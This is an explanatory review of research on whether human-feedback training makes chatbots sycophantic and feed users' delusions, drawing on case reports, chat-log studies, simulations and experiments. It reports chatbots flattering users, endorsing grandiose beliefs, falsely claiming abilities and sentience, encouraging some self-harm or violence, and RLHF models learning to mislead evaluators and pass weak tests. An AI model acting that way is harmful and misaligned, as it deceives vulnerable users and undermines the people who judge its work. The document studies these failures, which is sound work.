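# Whether training on human feedback makes chatbots encourage delusions, and the rival explanations

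## The behaviour to be explained and the stages of training

Since the spring of 2025, newspapers and medical journals have described people who came to hold false and often grandiose beliefs during long conversations with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In many of these accounts, the chatbot praised the belief and built on it. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement concerns how developers train chatbots.

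One of the most fully documented cases began in May 2025, when Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on his entire conversation history. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks it told him that his ideas formed a revolutionary mathematical framework that could crack the encryption protecting global payments, and that he should warn people. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He stopped believing in the framework after describing the whole story to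 Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

The press calls such cases "AI psychosis", but this is not a diagnosis. The phrase spread in 2025. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, begins its history with a Reddit thread from late April titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", which drew over 1,500 replies before magazines and newspapers covered the subject. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, while psychosis also covers hallucinations and disordered thinking, so some researchers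 prefer "AI-associated delusions". The psychiatric viewpoint *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* keeps the phrase, but only as a descriptive label.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the worry in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, before the label existed. According to PsyPost, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, might set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the machine confirmed far-fetched ideas. His only cases were imagined. The later editorial *Chatbots and delusions* describes the 2023 concern as speculation that case reports have since substantiated. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds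 that his certainty is uninteresting until someone tests the hypothesis.

How often chatbots make people ill is a separate question from why they reply as they do. A chatbot that endorsed every theory put to it might harm very few people, because few users bring it a delusion, but its replies would still need explaining. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company has validated the figure, and that it does not separate delusions linked to AI from other psychosis. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States reviewed the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classified 28 (0.013%)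 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of these cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. The study covers a single site and uses a rating system without clinical validation.

### Four kinds of false or flattering reply

The behaviour to be explained is delusion encouragement, in which a chatbot affirms, elaborates on or introduces a false belief that the user holds against the evidence. For example, a man says that his equations can break all encryption, and the chatbot tells him to alert the security services. The definition concerns the chatbot's replies, so it applies whether or not the user is ill.

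Sycophancy is broader than encouraging delusions. It means agreeing with, flattering or yielding to the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. A chatbot that calls a weak poem brilliant because its author sounds proud of it is sycophantic, even if no delusion is involved. A hallucination, which is unrelated to the psychiatric symptom of the same name, is a false statement that the user did nothing to suggest, such as a nonexistent book in a reading list. In role-play, the user asks for the fiction. If a novelist tells a chatbot to speak as an oracle who has chosen her, its replies might exactly match those in a delusional conversation, but she knows that she requested them.

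Real transcripts mix these. ChatGPT claimed that it could work on the mathematics while Brooks slept, which looks like a hallucination because it has no such ability. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that once Brooks had realised what was going on, ChatGPT told him repeatedly that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats, asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. This false claim is harder to classify, because it was also just what a distressed user would have wanted to hear. Role-play is a poor description of the case as a whole, because someone who asks for a reality check more than 50 times, as Brooks did, has not agreed to pretend.

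These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user who updates his beliefs perfectly rationally while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. He could still become dangerously confident in something false, even when they prevented the chatbot from hallucinating false claims. A chatbot can mislead a person with true statements by choosing only those that support his theory. The result comes from a simulation with an idealised user, so it shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it happens to real people.

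Delusion encouragement may be more than sycophancy with a worse outcome. Its definition includes introducing a belief, which goes beyond agreeing with what the user has said. In one conversation in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the user gave evidence against the claim that the AI was sentient, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence. A chatbot that was merely being agreeable would be expected to accept it. Most of the training experiments measure agreement or flattery, so applying their findings to delusions requires a separate argument each time.

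### The stages of training

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting those numbers in stages, which differ in the data they use and in who or what decides which outputs are better. For example, suppose a user writes, "I think I have discovered a new kind of mathematics."

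Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, typically web pages, books, articles and computer code. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability *p* to each possible next piece of text. The penalty is −log *p* for the piece that came next in the original, which is near zero if the model gave that piece a high probability and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Nobody grades the output, and human judgement enters only through the developers' choice of what text to include and filter out. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has had no training to act as an assistant. After the sentence about new mathematics, it might produce a congratulatory forum reply, a weary rebuttal from a mathematician or the second line of a novel, depending on what follows such sentences in its data and on the rest of the prompt.

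In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example conversations in which a suitable answer follows each instruction. The arithmetic is the same as before, and only the text differs. Paid writers write the answers following a company's guidelines, or developers generate them with another model and keep the ones they like. The model learns to imitate these finished answers, and so learns the judgement of whoever wrote or selected them. If the assistant in the examples responds warmly to amateur discoveries, the model learns to do so too.

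In preference training, a judge sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. The judge is usually a paid rater, but developers can also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks or the judgments of another AI model that applies written principles. Here, a rater might see one reply that calls the new mathematics exciting and another that asks for a proof.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate model that gives an answer a number *r* meant to predict how much people would prefer it. In the usual version they choose the numbers so that

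probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Two answers with equal scores should split the judges evenly; a lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points to about 88%. The formula has no term for the judge's reasons. A rater who chose the enthusiastic reply because it was accurate and one who chose it because it was pleasant leave the same mark in the data. In the second step the chatbot writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so the chatbot is maximising *r* minus β times the drift, with β setting how tight the leash is. Most of the answers that shape the chatbot in this step have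 therefore never passed before a human being, only before a model's estimate of what one would prefer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the same pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. In effect, β × log(new probability / old probability) replaces *r* in the formula above. The judgement still comes from whoever compared the answers. In its standard form, DPO learns only from stored pairs, while RLHF also learns from answers the chatbot generates during training.

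Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming exercises with automatic tests. A program, rather than a human rater, checks whether the answer matches or the code passes. This stage doesn't score replies to our would-be mathematician, because no answer key covers them. But it changes the same set of numbers that produces such replies, so it may alter the chatbot's manner as a side effect.

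Companies repeat and interleave these stages, and the order after pretraining varies. People shape the model at several points, by choosing documents, writing examples and comparing answers. In the dispute about delusions, "human feedback" means the comparisons and ratings of answers, not the examples written for SFT.

### Three explanations, and three meanings of "produces"

According to the rater-feedback explanation, people who judge answers reward agreement and praise, so training on their judgements makes models agree with users even when this encourages a deluded user's false beliefs.

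According to the pretraining explanation, the model learned the behaviour, or the material for it, from ordinary text before anyone rated its responses. Human writing is full of people who go along with each other and stories in which an unknown amateur turns out to be the chosen one.

On the stochastic-parrot view, language models string together likely word forms without reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning. The chatbot would then have no belief or attitude to explain. It would only produce text resembling what people write after similar messages, and the user would take that text for another mind's agreement.

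Clinicians mostly give the rater-feedback explanation, but they differ on who the raters are. Østergaard attributes the behaviour to optimisation using feedback from users. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise traces sycophancy to responses that users rate positively, and also to the aim of sustaining engagement. Au Yeung and colleagues attribute it to paid annotators who prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Evidence about one group may not hold for the other, because a user has a stake in their own theory that an annotator comparing replies to a stranger's message does not.

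In the Times investigation, reprinted by DT Next, the Stanford computer scientist Jared Moore speculated that chatbots may have picked up the narrative arcs of thrillers and science fiction from their training data, which is close to the pretraining explanation. Two other possible explanations don't belong to any one of these positions. One is the example answers used in SFT, and the other is the conversation itself, which grows longer and stranger while the model's parameters stay fixed.

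A good deal of confusion comes from the claim that human feedback "produces" the behaviour, which can mean three things. It may mean that feedback creates the behaviour. Suppose that a test found delusion encouragement in 2% of replies just before preference training and in 40% just after; that would be close to creation. It may mean that feedback amplifies something already there, as a rise from 20% to 40% would suggest. Or it may mean only that feedback fails to remove the behaviour, so that a model which encouraged delusions in 40% of replies beforehand still does so in 40%, or perhaps 30%, afterwards. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

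Each meaning requires a different fix. If feedback creates the behaviour, better judgements should nearly eliminate it. If feedback amplifies it, neutral judgements would only return it to its earlier level. In the last case, developers would have to train against it deliberately.

Writers switch between these meanings without saying so. In their abstract, Au Yeung and colleagues describe sycophancy as a tendency that preference training reinforces, which is amplification. A few pages later they describe it as a property that models internalise through RLHF, which sounds like creation. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that companies have tried to stop the behaviour and failed, and quotes OpenAI's announcement that its GPT-5 model cut sycophantic replies on a targeted test from 14.5% to less than 6%. This result, an example of incomplete removal, shows that further training can reduce sycophancy,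 but not which stage of training produced it.

The result also depends on which earlier model the chatbot is compared with. Someone who finds more flattery in a finished chatbot than in its base model has measured the combined effect of SFT and preference training, and may blame the raters for flattery the model learned from the example answers. Separating the two effects requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages. Commercial developers seldom release these, but some developers of open models do.

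## What chatbots do in delusional conversations, and whether agreement accounts for it

Sycophancy is easy to test: a researcher can state a wrong answer, ask the question and see whether the model agrees. The results apply to delusions only if chatbots encourage them mainly by agreeing with the user. The most direct way to check is to read the conversations, as Jared Moore and colleagues did for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026.

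### What the chat logs contain

Moore's team obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some uploaded their logs to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few after investigating their stories. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, but one person's log accounts for 121,415 of them and another's for 125. Where the files recorded the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025.

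The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up a list of 53 behaviours and cut it to 28, each with a written definition and examples. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, score the messages from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, with the three preceding messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7, or 9 for behaviours involving harm and a few others. To check the labels, seven of the researchers judged 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers, with three of them judging each message.

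Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its false alarms far outnumbered its missed matches, 116 to 8, partly because half the sample consisted of messages it had already flagged. But in the other half, a random sample, Gemini found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. The shares in the table are therefore probably too high overall, though Gemini identified some behaviours much more reliably than others. Each share is an average of the 19 participants' rates, and the last column covers only the messages in the check that Gemini had flagged.

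| What the chatbot does | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or endorses the user's ideas, efforts or feelings | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the ideas historic or cosmic importance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claims abilities that it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user has said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a belief that is impossible or wildly implausible | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
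| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Claims a connection with the user that nobody else has | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Says that other people admire the user, or will | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Explains away contrary evidence | 2.7% | none flagged |

In the check, the human raters most often confirmed claims of sentience and romantic interest. They confirmed fewer than four in ten claims of cosmic importance and of invented abilities, but they checked only 20 messages per behaviour. Romantic interest makes up roughly a fifth of all chatbot messages in the logs, more than twice the average rate per person, because some of the heaviest users saw a great deal of it.

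The participants selected themselves, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the table describes conversations that had already gone wrong. There was also no comparison group. Praise appeared in 65% of messages, but nobody applied the same labels to conversations with people asking for help with a job application, where the rate might also be high. We can't use the table to estimate how likely a chatbot is to respond this way when a new user brings it a strange idea. Audits that send the same scripted messages to several chatbots can address that question.

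### Agreeing with a belief and adding to it

Praise and restatement are agreement in the ordinary sense, since both start from something the user has said. The study's category of sycophancy also includes claims of cosmic importance, claims of a unique connection and the dismissal of contrary evidence. A chatbot could agree with everything a user wrote without doing any of these. By the study's definition, more than 70% of chatbot messages are sycophantic (more than 80% according to another passage). Even this wider category excludes claims of sentience, declarations of love and invented abilities.

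Some of the case summaries describe chatbots supplying the false idea, so agreement alone does not explain how these exchanges began. After a chatbot gave one participant an erroneous explanation of physics, they came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another participant asked for mind-blowing insights into philosophy and reality, and the chatbot produced a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user and chatbot then developed together. The chatbot that dismissed a user's evidence against AI sentience also persuaded that user they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress.

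However, agreement may explain more of the second group than it first appears to. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience. A user who writes "I love you" makes it fairly clear what reply they would like. The definition of romantic interest also includes role-play between the user and the chatbot, so some of those messages are fiction that the user requested.

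The chatbots also did not go along with everything. The researchers verified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. After the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts about others, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time and encouraged it a third of the time, although human raters confirmed just 3 of the 10 messages that Gemini had flagged as facilitating violence. If the chatbots were simply agreeable, they would be expected to respond to both kinds of message in the same way. They may have resisted self-harm more because developers have written specific rules about suicidal users.

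Chatbots introduced false beliefs in some of these cases, but we don't know in what proportion. That proportion would be the most useful number for separating agreement from invention. None of the 28 labels records who introduced a belief, and Gemini could rarely have worked it out from three earlier messages.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, get closer to an answer by analysing the order of messages in the logs of 19 such users. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. This difference alone doesn't show that the chatbots were leading, because their messages tend to be longer and so have more room for a delusional claim. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time. They estimated separately how each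 party's delusional messages affected the other's later messages and its own.

A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later ones, but this effect took two and a half turns to halve, so it built up when such messages came close together. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply, while the user's raised them by about a quarter.

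The chatbot's sharp response to the user looks like agreement. The slower effect looks more like the chatbot staying consistent with its own earlier messages, which a test of agreement with the user would not detect. But Mehta and colleagues could only observe which messages followed which. If a conversation stays on a delusional topic for an hour, the chatbot's earlier messages will predict its later ones even if they don't influence them.

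### How agreement alone could mislead a rational user

Agreement could cause most of the harm even if chatbots do more than agree. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their example concerns vaccine safety, but the same numbers work for a man who thinks he may have found a way to break encryption. His method doesn't work. Each test result looks either good or bad. If the method worked, three-fifths of the results would look good, but because it doesn't, only two-fifths do. The man knows both figures and starts out 50% confident that his method works. Each round of conversation has four steps.

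1. The man says whether he thinks the method works. He chooses at random in proportion to his confidence, so at 70% he says that it works in seven rounds out of ten.
2. The chatbot looks at two test results.
3. The chatbot reports one result. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing the report that will most increase his confidence in what he has just said, and making up the result if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two results at random and reports it truthfully.
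4. The man updates his confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. At this stage he assumes that every report is honest and that the chatbot picked it at random.

Sycophancy here means π, the share of replies that the chatbot chooses because they support the user's latest statement. The chatbot has no plan to convince the user of anything.

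Suppose that in the first round he says the method works, and the chatbot reports a good result. Bayes' rule gives

probability that it works = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

A second good report takes him to 69% and a third to 77%. Each good report multiplies the odds he gives the method by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each bad report divides them by 1.5. Once he has heard 12 more good reports than bad ones, he is over 99% confident, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Good reports also become more frequent as his confidence grows. At 77% he says that the method works in about three rounds out of four, so a sycophantic chatbot gives him good news about that often.

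The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users spiralled. The rate was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of all users spiralled when every reply was sycophantic. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about the world, so users end up certain of whichever answer they favoured early on. The researchers cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy of real models.

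They also simulated a chatbot that made up results at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. In the model, then, false results do some harm even when they are random, but they do more when they follow the user's opinion.

#### When the chatbot says only true things

The next version of the chatbot may choose which of two true results to report but may not invent one. If the man says that his method works, the chatbot can report a good result whenever at least one of the two is good. The chance that both are bad is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so he hears good news 64% of the time, even though only 40% of all results are good. Although the chatbot reports only true results, he hears good news slightly more often than the 60% he would expect if the method worked and the chatbot were impartial.

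The evidence still favors the truth. When he voices doubt, the chatbot looks for a bad result and finds one 84% of the time. If every reply is sycophantic, the good and bad reports cancel out on average when he is about 71% confident in the false belief. Below that level, the reports tend to bring him back to the truth, and above it they tend to move him further away. Three good reports in a row would take him from 50% to 77%, past that level. This is why requiring the chatbot to be truthful makes spirals rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

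#### When the user suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues then let the user know how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for the value of π, which he has to infer from the conversation. A run of good reports could now mean either that the method works or that the chatbot is flattering him, and a rational user has to give some weight to both explanations.

A simpler case shows why some danger remains. The chatbot may invent results, and the user knows that exactly half of its replies are sycophantic. After he says that the method works, he should expect a good report 80% of the time if he is right and 70% of the time if he is wrong. A good report therefore raises his confidence in the method from 50% to about 53%, compared with 60% for the trusting user. He has discounted the flattery correctly, but the report is still weak evidence because it might be honest, and some users will, by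 bad luck, get a long run of good reports.

In the simulations, informed users spiralled much less often than trusting ones. Their rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. It fell when 60% or more were, because the flattery became obvious. Among informed users, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that invented things, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

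However, Ville's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, limits how often a user who correctly understands the chatbot can become confident in a falsehood. If he starts at 50% confidence, he can reach 99% in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy he considered possible. In the model, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the danger, and the remaining risk matters mainly because chatbots have so many users.

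#### What the model leaves out

The researchers set π by hand. They mention RLHF as the source of sycophancy in their introduction, but the calculation doesn't depend on where the sycophancy comes from. A chatbot that learned to agree from internet forums, or from example answers written by contractors, would produce the same curves. The results therefore aren't evidence for one account of training over another.

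Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised when people are. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that people are vulnerable. The trusting user in the model is rational only given his mistaken belief that the chatbot is impartial, and a stubborn person who ignored chatbots altogether would not be vulnerable to them.

The user's initial confidence matters more to whether agreement accounts for delusions. The simulated user is 50% confident in the idea before the conversation begins, but hardly anyone starts out that confident that they have broken the world's encryption. In this model, someone who gave the idea one chance in a million would voice it about once in a million rounds, and the chatbot would support his disbelief in nearly all the rest. Agreement can inflate a belief that the user already takes seriously, but something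 else has to make him take it seriously. That could be his own state of mind or a chatbot that proposes the idea. The simulated chatbot can't do that, because it can only invent evidence about a question already under discussion.

The Brooks case also fits the model badly. In the simulation, the chatbot supports a user's doubts when he voices them, so a sycophantic chatbot should have answered at least some of Brooks's requests for a reality check by agreeing that the theory looked doubtful. Instead, ChatGPT reassured him every time. It might have done so because it responded to what he hoped to hear rather than to what he had just said, or because it kept to its own earlier statements, as Mehta's analysis suggests. The model includes neither possibility.

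Tests of sycophancy thus measure reasonably well how far a chatbot will reinforce a belief the user has stated, but they are a poor measure of how often it will introduce a new one or tell a lonely user that it is conscious. If a stage of training made a model more agreeable without changing those other habits, a test of agreement would make that stage look responsible for the whole problem.

### Experiments on people's beliefs

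*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports the closest test of the mechanism in humans. Its 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people who try puzzles of this kind guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were, then received another set of numbers. For one group, the chatbot was told to choose sets that fitted the guess. For a second group it chose sets that contradicted the guess, and for a third it gave random even numbers. For the fourth, the chatbot had no instructions about how to choose.

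Only 5.9% of people using the uninstructed chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The chatbot users' confidence still rose by an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, while the random group's fell by 56.8 points as their guesses failed. Results were similar with the chatbot instructed to confirm, where 8.4% of people found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

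This resembles the truthful sycophant in the simulation, because every set of numbers obeyed the rule. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so warm praise did no more harm than the default choice of examples. But the rise in confidence was small, and nobody in the study had anything at stake. The default chatbot's examples may also not have come from a tendency to please, because 8, 10, 12 is a natural continuation of 2, 4, 6. Batista and Griffiths list RLHF as one of several possible causes, along with a tendency to interpret requests for help as requests for confirmation and a tendency to continue a text in keeping with what came before.

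Other experiments have used opinions that people hold outside the laboratory. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants first stated their view on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views with more certainty. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and further above average, which at least loosely resembles the grandiosity in the chat logs. Ordinary chatbots, which were not instructed to be sycophantic, had no effect on political attitudes.

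In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one part, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants read about a dispute and a reply from either a sycophantic model or one instructed to be critical. A single exposure to the sycophantic version left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But because the comparison was a critical chatbot, some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler.

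The same caution applies to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which novices took a quiz before and after working with a chatbot. The less sycophantic version turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The more sycophantic version therefore missed chances to correct errors, which is a milder harm than making them worse.

In the largest test with a proper baseline, however, talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people less attached to their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the person's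 initial leaning than against it. Among people who talked to it, the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to grow.

This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Sycophancy still had an effect, since a version instructed to flatter more narrowed the gap less. But even that version didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

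This result is evidence against the idea that sycophantic chatbots generally drive people towards extremes, but it is much weaker evidence about delusions. A chatbot has useful information to offer about an investment decision, and the conversations covered one task at a time, whereas Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks about a theory that had no good evidence for it. An average can also hide a small group of people who are badly harmed. Even in Chandra's simulations, many users of a highly sycophantic chatbot became confident of the truth while others spiralled into false beliefs. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, and Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical because it would mean trying to give people delusions.

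## The rater-feedback explanation, step by step

The rater-feedback explanation has three premises. First, people who compare answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with the person asking. Second, a reward model fitted to their choices gives agreement a higher score. Third, training the chatbot to score higher makes it agree more often. Each premise needs its own evidence, because a small preference among raters could vanish when developers fit the reward model, or grow a great deal when they use that model to train the chatbot.

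Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence on all three. The project came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and began with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants reviewed an argument more kindly when the user claimed to like it and more harshly when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user challenged its answers by asking whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. But developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so to learn whether the feedback was to blame, the researchers had to look at what raters had chosen.

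### Whether raters prefer agreement

Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset records which of two chatbot answers crowd-workers preferred. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from it and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula much like the one used for reward models:

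probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

Each φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of the corresponding feature. A positive weight on agreement means that raters more often choose the answer that agrees with the user when the two answers match on everything else.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the researchers had set aside, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A rater would therefore pick the agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one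 perhaps 56 times in 100. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

One objection is that users are often right. If someone writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a rater who picks the answer that agrees is rewarding accuracy. The formula has a separate term for truthfulness, but GPT-4 supplied those labels and may have got some wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human comparisons and finds that in many cases where raters preferred validation, the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate. People often favoured the more validating response in hh-rlhf, where crowd-workers play the part of the user, and in Chatbot Arena, a public site where real users vote between two models' answers, but they often marked it down in the third dataset, Community Alignment. The paper concludes that these findings weaken the simple story that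 annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

A test that uses only false claims avoids the objection. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how probable Claude 2 rated each one. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One reply corrects the user and explains why, and the other endorses the misconception. To make the endorsement as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers without internet access chose between the two replies.

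The crowd-workers tended to choose the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This suggests that many of the bad choices were mistakes. A worker who believes that the sun looks yellow from space will prefer the reply that confirms it, whether or not the user has said so first. Such mistakes are different from a preference for agreement, and they should matter less for delusions. Most raters would easily recognise that a sentient machine has not chosen a stranger, though Allan Brooks's mathematics would have been harder for them to judge.

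The people who chat with a model may be easier to please than outside raters. Batista and Griffiths report that in earlier experiments, users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

### Errors that raters fail to notice

If raters make mistakes, training might teach a model to exploit those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

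The researchers ran RLHF with three kinds of reward and compared each model before and after. Accuracy barely changed, but people approved of the models' work more often and caught fewer of the errors in it.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
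| Reading, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

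These findings are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to game. They corrected and re-ran one of the three settings, and the effect did not appear. They haven't re-run the other two, and they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the original results give that claim little support until someone reproduces them.

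Even if the numbers hold up, they concern persuasion more than sycophancy. The evaluators had not told the model what they believed, so it had no opinion to agree with. In the programming task, the reward came from the two simplest tests rather than from people. Wen and colleagues used these tests as a stand-in for human judgement because their evaluators usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests. The experiment is more relevant to the elaborate technical arguments in some delusional conversations, which a layperson can't check, than to the chatbot's praise.

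### What the reward model learns

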